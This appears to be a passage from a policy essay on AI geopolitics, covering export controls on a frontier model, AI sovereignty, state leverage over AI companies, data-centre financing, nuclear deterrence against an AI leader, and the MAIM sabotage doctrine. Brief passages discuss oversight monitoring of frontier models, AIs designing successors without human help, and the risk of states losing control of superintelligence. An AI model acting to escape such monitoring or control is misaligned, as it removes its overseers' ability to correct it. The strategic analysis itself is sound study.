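The exemption for online access matters because hosted models are the ones a government can monitor and cut off. If the ministry used its licences to hold back open releases, foreigners would have to rent Chinese models as they rent American ones. They could keep the versions they had already downloaded, but these would soon be outdated. If the length of task that the leading models can handle keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about tenfold within a year.

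### Why a cut-off encourages substitutes

Farrell and Newman argue that countries stay with a hub only while the benefits exceed the costs. Switching to an alternative is worthwhile when the expected yearly loss from being cut off is greater than the extra yearly cost of the alternative. If the alternative costs an extra $10 billion a year and a cut-off would cost $100 billion, the country should switch once it thinks the chance of a cut-off in any year is above 10%.

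A government that uses a chokepoint raises everyone's estimate of p, including that of countries it has no quarrel with. As more countries look for substitutes, the suppliers of those substitutes can spread their costs over more customers, so A falls. After the United States cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from its suppliers in 2018, the Chinese government began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. Western threats to exclude Russia from SWIFT led it to explore other payment systems. Pax Silica is partly a response of the same kind, since one of its aims is to reduce dependence on minerals from China.

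The political scientist Daniel Drezner, whom Farrell and Newman cite, thought a hub would be most likely to lose its position if America's allies left it. Allies control important nodes themselves and are better able to build alternatives. Europe's behaviour in June 2026 shows why they might not leave. Three days after the Fable order, the European Commission cited the order as another reason for technological independence (Connor Jones, 2026, *US clampdown on Anthropic models sends EU sovereignty surge into overdrive*). Ten days later, with the order still in force, the Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration. The Commission had a stronger reason to leave than before, but no alternative of the same quality.

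How quickly a country can replace what it loses also affects how a government should use its leverage. China could spend years building a chip industry because export controls hurt it slowly. A country that relied on a foreign model to run much of its administration and industry would have only days to react if it lost access. It would therefore have to prepare a substitute while the service still worked, when the expense is hardest to justify to voters.

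### What countries without frontier models can do

*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) defines AI sovereignty as the extent to which a country independently controls its AI technologies. It proposes measuring this by the share of the country's compute that is its own and the share of its frontier models that it built. It compares AI to air power, in which a country that buys foreign jets depends on the seller for as long as it flies them. By one estimate, from Volt Europa's *Statement on export controls for Anthropic Fable 5* (2026), the European Union relies on foreign providers for about 70% of its cloud infrastructure, so its sovereignty in cloud services would be about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

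A country could raise its score to 1 by giving up all foreign services, but it would then have less AI than before, so a higher score does not always mean more power. Ownership also protects against some cut-offs better than others. The US government could not easily switch off a French company's data centre full of Nvidia chips, but it could refuse to let the company buy more chips.

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, warns that countries without frontier AI will by default suffer the disruption it causes and get little of the benefit. He expects the gap to grow because American companies can use their best models to develop the next ones and restrict what others receive. Other countries would remain customers, and might eventually be too weak to refuse demands for land, resources or military bases. Leicht accepts that a head start of a few months matters little if a new product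 takes two years to reach production. It would matter more once automated factories could put a discovery to use quickly.

The warning applies most strongly to countries that have nothing the leader needs. China's lag, measured in months, has not grown since 2023, which suggests that a large, determined follower can avoid becoming a permanent customer. Most countries lack China's engineers and budget, but they can choose among partial remedies.

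One remedy is to hold on to scarce inputs. As AI lowers the price of intellectual work, the physical inputs it still needs become more valuable, including Dutch chipmaking machines, Korean memory chips, and the factories and clinical trials that turn an AI's ideas into medicines. Leicht advises governments to stop foreigners from buying such businesses cheaply. This gives the leading state a reason to treat its suppliers well, but also to build the same industries at home.

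Countries with land and electricity could host data centres for American companies and ask in return for access to the same models that American customers get. Leicht recommends making these deals with companies, which would then lobby Washington on their hosts' behalf. In the Fable case, Anthropic objected to the order but obeyed it at once, so such a deal might shorten a cut-off but would not prevent one.

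The most ambitious option is for several countries to pool their money and compute to build a frontier model. Leicht puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years for a group that might include the European Union, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea. They could afford this, at roughly 0.4% of their combined output each year, but obtaining the chips would be harder. The project would need about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell-class chips, equivalent to some 7.5 million H100s, or more than two fifths of the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025. The American government could block the sale. The group could threaten in return to withhold lithography machines and memory, but its members would have to stay united under American pressure. Leicht thinks the project probably won't happen.

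Europe is so far attempting something much smaller. The European Union has scaled down its plans for AI "gigafactories", or computing centres, and repeatedly delayed a law on cloud services and AI, according to AI Frontiers. In November 2026 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that Europe planned seven gigafactories for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*. These centres could run open models, which would keep essential services working during a cut-off even if the models were some months behind the best.

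Other countries can also play the United States and China off against each other. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 states signed an agreement in July 2026 to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization, a rival to the American-led groups. A government that could turn to either side can ask both for lower prices and firmer guarantees. Its bargaining position depends on how good the second-best supplier is, so a wider American lead would weaken that position even if Washington never threatened anyone.

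## Whether the leading state can command its companies and pay for its lead

Washington kept foreigners from using Fable 5 because Anthropic obeyed its order. American companies own the country's frontier models, decide when to release them and sell them in much of the world. The US government can use the American lead only as far as it can direct or tax these companies. China's government has more ways to direct its companies, but it also pays for more of what they do.

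American AI companies depend little on public money. Segal puts federal spending on AI research outside defence at about $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025, against more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024. Public money drove the country's earlier advances in nuclear physics, spaceflight and the internet, which gave officials a say in those technologies from the start.

In an October 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Niall Ferguson, the Oxford researcher Lisa Klaassen and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt compare AI to the technologies that built earlier empires. In the Chinese translation, 虎嗅网's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026), they write that the Dutch and English East India companies could mint coins, raise armies, collect taxes and negotiate with kings as equals. AI companies can do none of this. The way the English company ended may be a more useful precedent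 than the powers it held. The British state did acquire what the company had built, but the Crown took over its territories only in 1858, 85 years after Parliament began to regulate the company.

### The tools each government has

| Tool | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Military and civilian contracts, a small part of the largest companies' revenue | Orders from public bodies and state-owned firms |
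| Export licensing | Can stop foreign sales of chips and access to hosted models | Draft controls on 23 AI technologies, with online access exempt |
| Security requests | Companies can refuse unless a law backs the request | A 2017 law obliges companies to help the intelligence agencies |
| Voluntary accords | The main tool for AI safety | Less needed, since regulators review public chatbots before launch |
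| Ownership | Rare, though the government bought about a tenth of Intel in 2025 | State-owned firms, and small stakes in private ones that come with board seats |
| Party committees | None | Present in most large private companies |
| Taxation | 21% of profits, and less on some foreign income | 25% of profits, or 15% for approved high-technology companies |

### What Washington can obtain

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which later reports list as SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their frontier models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works,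 hire an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of the whole system.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). On 3 December the companies and the White House's AI task force set deadlines for four of the accord's goals (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*). The internal teams and outside auditors should be in place by 31 December. The control standards and board reviews are due in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

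In little more than two months, the government got six fierce competitors to accept the same outline of controls and dates for putting them in place, but it did not gain the power to delay a release, choose the auditors or decide who may buy a model. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the three largest cloud companies, did not sign. Both had signed an earlier White House pledge, also non-binding, to meet their data centres' energy needs without passing the cost to consumers, according to BingX's *US Tech Giants Sign White House "Ratepayer Protection" Pledge*.

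The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, made a more demanding request. OpenAI and Anthropic had each found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet, and had told the government. *The New York Times* then reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause this research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026). On 5 December the companies said in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that they were withholding their methods and had restricted access to the findings, but they announced no pause. The NSA seems to have obtained early warning and secrecy, which the companies had their own reasons to offer. It is not public whether they also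 paused the research.

In the Fable case, Anthropic resisted persuasion but obeyed an order, which shows how much difference legal force makes. But export law only lets the government forbid things. A state that wanted to turn an AI lead into a larger share of world output might need its companies to serve domestic firms first, or to share their best private models with those firms, and an export ban cannot compel either.

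Procurement gives companies a reason to do what the government wants. According to Jacobin's *How Big Tech Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bombs* (2026), Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all opposed military uses of their AI at the start of 2024 but changed their positions within a year because of the prospect of Pentagon money. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

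But the government is a small customer. The contracts the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025 were worth at most $200 million each. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep it out of defence work, and Anthropic sued. The company kept growing despite the dispute, and its revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, twelve times the figure a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026).

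The White House also wants to know more about what the models can do. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to report to it informally, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. Better information helps officials decide when to intervene, but getting it still depends on the access that companies give the testers.

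The companies also influence the government. In December 2025 Trump signed an order to protect them from differing U.S. state laws, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls inconsistent and costly. *Democracy, Control, or Competitiveness* (Fortunato, 2026) describes the relationship as "mutual capture", because Washington has tied its strategy to a few companies that answer to their shareholders.

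Taxes could give the state a share of AI profits from every country, but at present they bring in little. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter. Companies that do make profits can deduct the full cost of new servers in the year they install them, which postpones much of their tax for as long as they keep adding servers. American law also taxes much of their foreign income at about 14% instead of 21%, and other governments may tax it first.

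### What Beijing can obtain

China set out to build its position in AI. Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt date the effort to a 2017 plan in which the State Council, China's cabinet, called for the country to lead the world in AI by 2030 and for "backbone" AI companies to achieve this. The government then mobilised ministries, local governments and state banks. They contrast this with the United States, whose position grew out of private capital, light regulation and improvised export controls.

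The Chinese state can also influence a private company from the inside. In 2021 a state-backed firm bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of its three board seats. Companies also know that the state can punish defiance. In November 2020 regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group's share sale two days before trading was due to start, after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in public. Five months later they fined Ant's affiliate Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion.

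Chinese companies still pursue their own commercial interests, so Fortunato goes too far in arguing that Beijing abolishes the tension between public and private power. Some of these companies train their best models on restricted American chips in South-East Asia while their government promotes Chinese ones. Political pressure also cannot fix a chip's technical problems. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's processors, but the company went back to Nvidia's after repeated technical failures.

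Government control may also reduce private investment. Investors have less reason to fund a company whose share sale the government might cancel, which may explain the 23-fold gap in private AI investment between the United States and China. Washington can restrain its richer companies but can't easily direct them. Beijing has more control over what its companies do, though it has to provide more of their funding itself.

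### What the American lead costs

Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). Together they plan to spend up to $740 billion, or more than 2% of American GDP, though some of it is for warehouses and other things unrelated to AI. The four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025.

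Their longer-term commitments are larger. By late October these companies and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending on data centres, equipment, energy and leases, some of which last 30 years. The figure, which includes some unrelated items, is Bloomberg's count, as reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026).

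Until recently the largest companies could pay for most of their building from profits. Alphabet and Meta now spend more than their businesses bring in, so they have to use savings, borrow or sell shares. In October 2025 Meta sold $30 billion of bonds and arranged about $27 billion of financing for a Louisiana data centre through a joint venture, which kept that debt off its own accounts.

The companies that build the models rely even more on future revenue. Anthropic has about $895 billion of spending commitments, equal to 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. It can meet them only if revenue keeps growing quickly or investors keep supplying money. Investors have been willing so far. OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Basu. At that valuation, it could raise $30 billion by selling about 2% of the company. If share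 prices fell, AI companies would have to sell larger stakes to raise the same amount.

These risks are connected because cloud companies expect part of their revenue to come from the money that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to spend with them. If demand for AI fell short of expectations, the model companies would struggle to pay for their computing, and the cloud companies would have less income to repay their debts. Shareholders and lenders would bear the first losses. A new owner could run the data centres, but their chips would soon be outdated if nobody paid for replacements.

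### How China pays

In China the state takes on more of the risk at the start. Its third national chip fund, set up in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), about a third of it from six large state banks. In January 2025 the Bank of China promised the AI industry a trillion yuan of finance over five years. Local governments add their own subsidies. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several provinces were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips, which need more power for the same work.

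State banks can wait longer for a return than private investors usually will, so China could keep building through a slump that stopped American companies. But banks that lend for political reasons may also fund projects that never become useful, and the losses fall on the state. Many local governments are already short of money, and in November 2024 Beijing approved a plan to refinance 10 trillion yuan of their hidden debts.

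### Leadership, commitments and welfare

Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt suggest that the contest may depend less on who builds AGI first than on who can afford to keep competing. According to 虎嗅网's summary, they argue that a great power can probably sustain only two of three things: technological leadership, strategic commitments around the world, and generous welfare at home. In 2024 the American government spent about $881 billion on interest, slightly more than the $874 billion it spent on defence.

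Britain is the main precedent cited for a leading state struggling to pay for its lead. In 1906 the Royal Navy launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so advanced that it made the rest of the British fleet obsolete and gave Germany a chance to catch up. British naval spending doubled between 1900 and 1914, while the government was also introducing old-age pensions. Infobae's *China, Estados Unidos y la carrera por un nuevo tipo de imperio* (2026) recounts that war debts forced Britain to sell imperial assets after 1945. By then government debt had reached about 249% of GDP.

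Britain's debt was low in 1914, even though it was already paying for a leading navy, an empire and pensions. Two world wars then raised the debt to 249%. The precedent therefore supports a narrower claim than the three authors make, since it is better evidence that war ruins a leading power than that technology and welfare do.

Investors pay for most American data centres, whereas the British government paid for the Royal Navy's ships. Federal AI research outside defence costs less than half a percent of what the US government spends on interest. The federal budget would be under much the same strain without AI, because the pressure comes mainly from pensions, health care, defence and past borrowing. The AI boom could make the strain worse by competing for savings and pushing up interest rates, or by ending in a crash that reduced tax revenue. The argument fits China's public funding of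 AI better, though China has fewer alliances to maintain and less generous welfare.

### How much growth would pay for all three

A country whose technology makes it richer can afford more of everything, including defense. In *America Revived*, Blackwill treats the prosperity that comes from technological dominance as the economic precondition for defending the United States and its allies.

The federal accounts for fiscal 2024 show how much growth that would take. The government collected about $4.92 trillion and spent about $5.87 trillion before interest, according to the Congressional Budget Office. If output rises by a proportion x, revenue rises with it, and spending rises a times as fast, then revenue covers spending before interest when

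x = (5.87 − 4.92) / (4.92 − 5.87a)

| How fast spending rises compared with output | Extra output needed | Extra growth a year, over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (a = 0) | 19% | 1.8 percentage points |
| A quarter as fast (a = 0.25) | 28% | 2.5 percentage points |
| Half as fast (a = 0.5) | 48% | 4 percentage points |
| Equally fast (a = 1) | No amount is enough | None is enough |

Furman's forecast of about 10% more output over ten years would fall well short even in the first row. Aldasoro and colleagues' forecast of 20 to 45% would be enough in the first row and in part or all of the second, but not in the third. Spending would probably rise somewhat, because new pensions follow average wages and the government has to pay nurses and soldiers enough to keep them. Helping people who lost their jobs to AI would raise spending further.

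A government does not have to close this gap if its economy grows as fast as its debt. The 2024 deficit, including interest, was about $1.8 trillion, and the debt held by the public was about $28 trillion. Borrowing at that rate increases the debt by about 6.5% a year. With inflation at 2%, the economy would have to grow by about 4.5% a year to keep up, more than twice its usual rate, and interest rates would have to stay where they were.

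The United States grew that fast in the 1960s, by about 4.5% a year. In that decade it went to the Moon, fought in Vietnam and created Medicare, and its debt still fell relative to GDP. This is a counterexample to the claim that a great power must give up one of the three goals. But the population was younger then and deficits were much smaller, so the same growth would help the budget less today.

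Growth from AI might also produce less tax revenue than earlier growth did. Taxes on personal income and payrolls supply more than four fifths of federal revenue, and AI could shift income from wages to company profits. If the government collected 10 cents of each extra dollar of output instead of the current 17, the 19% in the first row would rise to 33%. The federal government's ability to tax its AI companies therefore affects whether the lead can pay for itself.

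The economist Andrew Watt objects to the emphasis on debt, arguing that debts in a country's own currency call for careful policy but are not a crushing burden, since the government issues the money it repays them with. It matters more whether the country has enough workers, energy and equipment for everything it wants to do. Control of its currency makes a sudden American bankruptcy unlikely, but it does not remove the trade-off. If data centres, shipyards and hospitals need the same electricians and power lines, extra money will mainly raise the prices of both.

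Voters might also refuse to pay for commitments that the country could afford. Wertheim (2026) argues in *The End of Primacy Without Pain* that American aims abroad have become more demanding while Americans want more attention to problems at home. Faster growth would ease that conflict only if voters shared in the gains and were willing to spend some of them overseas.

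## Whether rival states could resist or stop the leader

North Korea has about 7% as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it extremely dangerous to invade. The political scientist James Fearon uses this example in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Before 1945, a state's safety depended on the size of its forces, and so on its population, economy and allies. A nuclear state can destroy an attacker's cities without first defeating its army, so a rival can't conquer it just by growing richer.

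Fearon compares conflicts between great powers before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and a poorer state that cares more about the issue may outbid a richer one. Sam Winter-Levy takes a similar view in an interview with 80,000 Hours, but adds that nuclear weapons do not end coercion or even rule out war.

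Nuclear weapons protect a country's territory and government better than its place in the world economy, because few people would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over a rival's growing output. A leader in AI could therefore come to produce more than half of world output without conquering its nuclear rivals. It would then have absolute economic preponderance but not a decisive strategic advantage, which requires the ability to dominate everyone else. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and the rest would need allies or other means to resist.

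### The claim that AI would overcome nuclear weapons

In *Situational Awareness*, the series that includes *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would bring military dominance as well as wealth. His model is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had time to dig in, but the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner reasons that if superintelligent researchers could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, a lead of one to three years would be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI improved itself quickly enough.

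Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this view the "dominance doctrine" and find versions of it among AI executives as well as strategists. In this doctrine, AI first automates AI research, so rivals can no longer catch up with the leader. The leader then uses its AI to develop and mass-produce new weapons, and stops every other AI programme by force or the threat of force. The doctrine also assumes that the leader can control its own AI.

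The table sets the capabilities Aschenbrenner expects against the obstacles that Fearon and Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, describe.

| Capability | Expected military effect | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Better sensors and analysis | Finding hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers | Decoys and unpredictable movement |
| Swarms of small drones | Disabling nuclear forces from inside the country | Jamming, physical barriers and constant losses |
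| Missile defence on a huge scale | Thousands of interceptors for each missile | Missiles that change course, and other means of delivery |
| Superhuman hacking | Shutting down an enemy's armed forces | Systems with no connection to outside networks |
| Robot factories | Outproducing every rival | The time needed to build them |

The leader could escape nuclear retaliation only if its first strike destroyed nearly all of a rival's weapons or its defences stopped nearly all of those that survived. For example, a rival might have 300 weapons, each with the same independent chance of surviving the strike and getting past the defences.

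| Share of weapons stopped | Average number that get through | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | Almost zero |
| 99% | 3 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% |

If a strike destroyed 99% of the weapons and a defence then stopped 90% of the rest, the last row would apply, and the leader would still have a one-in-four chance of suffering at least one nuclear explosion. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* discusses using tiny drones to disable an arsenal and says that dozens of warheads might survive, as in the first row.

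Real weapons would not fail independently. One successful attack on a command system might disable many of them, so Fearon recommends isolating these systems more thoroughly. One mistake in the attacker's plan might also leave many weapons intact. Fearon's main point is that the leader could not know its odds of success. The strike would depend on thousands of steps that nobody had tested together, and even a very intelligent machine can't estimate the reliability of such a plan without data. Rivals would also adapt. Russia decided to develop new ways to deliver nuclear weapons, including a nuclear-powered torpedo, seemingly in part because it worried about American missile defence.

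Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could take control of enemy leaders' minds, but he regards this as fanciful. The history of the past 80 years also supports the sceptics. The United States has had far better technology than North Korea for as long as North Korea has had nuclear weapons, yet has not found a safe way to disarm it. A lead of several months probably would not change that, though a much longer lead than any on record might.

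### From a model to a fielded force

An AI might design an excellent drone swarm in a day, but people would still have to build the factories, train the units and settle thousands of disputes over money and tactics. Karl Mueller of RAND, who also contributed to Kreps and colleagues' collection, assumes that major armed forces would need more than a few years to integrate AGI widely.

This delay alone would not close the gap. If both sides need three years to turn a design into a weapon, a follower whose AI is eight months behind will have the weapon eight months after the leader. But the delay gives the follower a chance to see what is coming and either copy the design or prepare a countermeasure, which may be much cheaper. In Ukraine, Weisiger notes, both armies have responded to drones with jammers and simple nets. Modern firepower also destroys equipment so fast that an army using AGI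 would have to replace its machines constantly, and its advantage would depend on how many it could make.

Fearon similarly suspects that the most important military effects will come from making the arms industry more productive. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette (2026) recommends that American forces use AI to exploit mass and deception, among other things. Mass depends on factories, and China leads in factory robots. A country with slightly worse models could therefore have the stronger force.

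Weisiger thinks technology gives the greatest advantage against armies unprepared for modern war. Gains against an advanced military that lacked AGI would be real but smaller. The Gulf War is therefore better evidence of what a leader in AI could do to a weak state than to China. Even victory may not bring control. The United States overthrew the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the political systems it wanted.

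### When states combine against a leader

States without a secure nuclear force have traditionally relied on balancing, which means arming or forming alliances to stop another state from becoming too strong. In the best-known account, from 1979, Kenneth Waltz argued that because no world government protects states from one another, they have reason to join the weaker side before the strongest can dominate them all. Stephen Walt amended the theory in the 1980s, arguing that states respond to threats and not to power alone. A strong state is more threatening if it is nearby, has forces suited to attack and seems to have aggressive intentions. This explains why western Europe allied with the United States after 1945 against the weaker but closer Soviet Union.

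Coalitions eventually defeated Napoleon and Hitler, but balancing can fail. Each state would like the others to do the work of opposing the leader, just as each country in Kindleberger's account would like another to steady the world economy. A leader can also make separate deals with its opponents, as the Chinese state of Qin did before it conquered its six main rivals between 230 and 221 BC.

William Wohlforth argued in 1999 that a large enough lead discourages balancing altogether. After the Soviet collapse, the United States was so far ahead that any state trying to organise a coalition would have faced great costs and had little hope of success. A simple calculation shows why this point can come before absolute preponderance. If the leader has a share s of the world's resources and the others can combine only a fraction c of theirs, the coalition outweighs the leader only while

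s < c/(1 + c)

| Fraction of their resources the others can combine | Leader's share at which it matches them |
|---|---|
| All | 50% |
| Three quarters | 43% |
| Half | 33% |
| A quarter | 20% |

The test of half of world output therefore assumes that all other states would pool all their resources against the leader. A leader with a third of world output could match the other states if they pooled only half of their resources. The United States has about a quarter of world output, and many of the richest countries are its allies, so a coalition against it would lack those countries unless they changed sides.

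Whether states resist a leader also depends on the kind of power it has. Jack Levy and William Thompson found that European states often allied against a dominant land power but seldom against the leading sea power, because a navy and a trading empire threatened their survival less than a large army next door. Other states might tolerate a commercial lead in AI for the same reason. Their behaviour in 2026 fits this explanation better than it fits Waltz's theory. The European Commission objected to the Fable order but still joined Pax Silica, and many governments deal with both Washington and Beijing.

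### A slow lead and a sudden one

A slow and visible lead would give other states time to respond but no obvious moment to act. A leader growing fast enough to go from a quarter of world output to half in 20 years would reach a third in about seven. If the other states could pool only half of their resources, the leader would match them at that point, so they would have about seven years to act. During that time they would probably be getting richer from the leader's products.

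If the leader's economy grew by 45% a year while the rest of the world grew by 3%, its share of world output would reach a third in little more than a year. Rivals would need longer than that to build alliances or new weapons. Their remaining options would be to accept the leader's terms, rely on nuclear weapons or attack the AI programme itself.

In the collection, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether faster progress is more dangerous. Kreps fears a long period in which neither side knows how far the other has got, and cites the repeated crises between the United States and the Soviet Union from 1945 to 1962. She thinks a faster race might lead to fewer mistakes if each side could follow the other's progress. Brundage replies that speed makes companies neglect safety, and that a state might feel it had to strike first if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear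 forces. Kreps's argument depends on transparency, which is limited when companies use new models in private before announcing them.

A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AI, so a false belief in an approaching superweapon could be as dangerous as a true one. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in a series of RAND exercises about a crisis over AGI, participants who believed the first state to get AGI would have an advantage recommended more aggressive action.

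China might not want to attack even if it were losing the AI race. Mueller suggests that its leaders might let the Americans build AGI first, then copy it and put it to better use. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider preventive war improbable, but more likely to come from a leader trying to preserve its monopoly on AGI than from a rival trying to prevent one. The leader would have the stronger forces and would know that its advantage might not last.

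### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed keeping the peace through the threat of preventive action, an arrangement they called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. They expected that any great power would disable a rival's superintelligence project before it succeeded, since that power would be in danger whether the rival controlled the superintelligence or lost control of it. If every state expected this, none would risk an open bid for dominance.

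The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side could retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, states would instead act before the threat had fully developed. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare it to American efforts to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. States would start with limited, covert interference and move towards open attacks only if the rival carried on. They would also discuss in advance what they would not tolerate, and agree on inspections where they could.

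Critics doubt that anyone could identify the right moment to act. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a nuclear attack is an unmistakable trigger. Hendrycks and Khoja propose using an "intelligence recursion" as the trigger, meaning a large fleet of AIs designing the next generation without human help. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) objects in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that a company can approach that point in steps too small to justify an attack. Claude's share of the research at Anthropic is already rising, and neither 50% nor 90% is an obvious threshold.

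Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence often works without a precise limit. The United States has hinted that it might use nuclear weapons in response to a severe cyberattack on its infrastructure, and no state has tested how severe the attack would have to be. The comparison is imperfect because a power grid failure would be obvious, whereas a company can automate its research in private. MIRI also considers the argument circular, because states are supposed to get inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections they would not know when to carry out the threat. Spies could supply some of the missing information. Hendrycks and Khoja think there would be time, because most forecasts put months or years between an intelligence recursion and superintelligence, though some critics think the gap could be days or weeks.

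It is also uncertain whether sabotage would stop a project. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by Mazarr, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the most advanced projects need enormous data centres that are hard to hide, and depend on fragile supply chains. Both arguments have merit. Even the Colossus 2 data centre has only about 6% as much compute as the world had at the end of 2025, so losing it would interrupt one company's work but leave most of America's capacity intact. Many Chinese models are trained in South-East Asia, where an attack would also hit a third country.

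In the war games that MIRI describes, the two sides repeatedly sabotaged each other's projects, slowing but never stopping them. If sabotage slowed both sides by a third, a follower that began six months' work behind would stay that far behind. If it slowed only the leader by a third, the follower would catch up in 18 months.

A threat that only delays a project may not deter anyone. Suppose success would be worth G to a state and a failed attempt would cost it C. If the state cares only about the average result, the threat deters it only when the chance of failure is above

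G/(G + C)

If a state would gain ten times as much from success as it would lose from failure, sabotage has to work more than 91% of the time to deter it. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr add in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) that a state that gives up loses its programme anyway, so it may as well take the risk. MIRI notes that cautious leaders might still hold back if sabotage were less likely to work. Hendrycks and Khoja say that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) would be useful even if it failed to stop a determined state, because it would encourage that state to avoid the riskiest methods and spend research money on protection.

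The most serious objection to MAIM is that it could start the war it is meant to prevent. Mazarr expects each government to become almost paranoid about the other and ready to attack on ambiguous evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja blame the race itself, and argue that states would be tempted to attack with or without written rules. They are probably right about the temptation, but MAIM is more convincing as a description of how a frightened state might behave than as a plan for stability. A published doctrine of sabotage would make accidents in data centres look like attacks, and it would commit governments to respond to events they could barely observe.

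### Taiwan

A war over Taiwan could lead to such attacks even if no one had reached a threshold in AI. Mueller notes that either side might attack the other's AI industry during the war to pressure its government or weaken its economy. In 2024 Aschenbrenner pointed out that forecasts for AGI and for China's readiness to invade Taiwan both centred on 2027, and compared the situation to having most of the world's uranium in Berlin in 1960. China could be ready to invade and still decide not to, but TSMC's factories give both governments another reason to care about the island.

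If the factories stopped, Nvidia would lose most of its supply, while Huawei could continue to make chips in China. A Chinese government that feared a permanent American lead might see this as a benefit of war. But war would be a poor way to stop a sudden lead, because chips already in American data centres would keep working. Chinese companies would also lose a source of the foreign chips that they rent or smuggle. Capturing the factories would not help China much, because they need parts and materials from countries that would probably stop supplying them.

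Taiwan's role in AI could make a crisis over the island harder to settle. In Fearon's auction, the risk of nuclear war rises with the value both sides place on what they are fighting over. A belief that whoever controls Taiwan's chips will control the future would raise that value for both, even if the belief were wrong.

### Agreements to keep rivals close

States could instead agree to limit how far any of them gets ahead. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did this for battleships, allowing the United States and Britain five tons each for every three of Japan's. It slowed the naval race for over a decade, until Japan withdrew. Aschenbrenner thinks a similar treaty on superintelligence would be unstable. The nuclear agreements of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so a few hidden ones would have made no difference. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a state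 could gain that lead through a secret programme.

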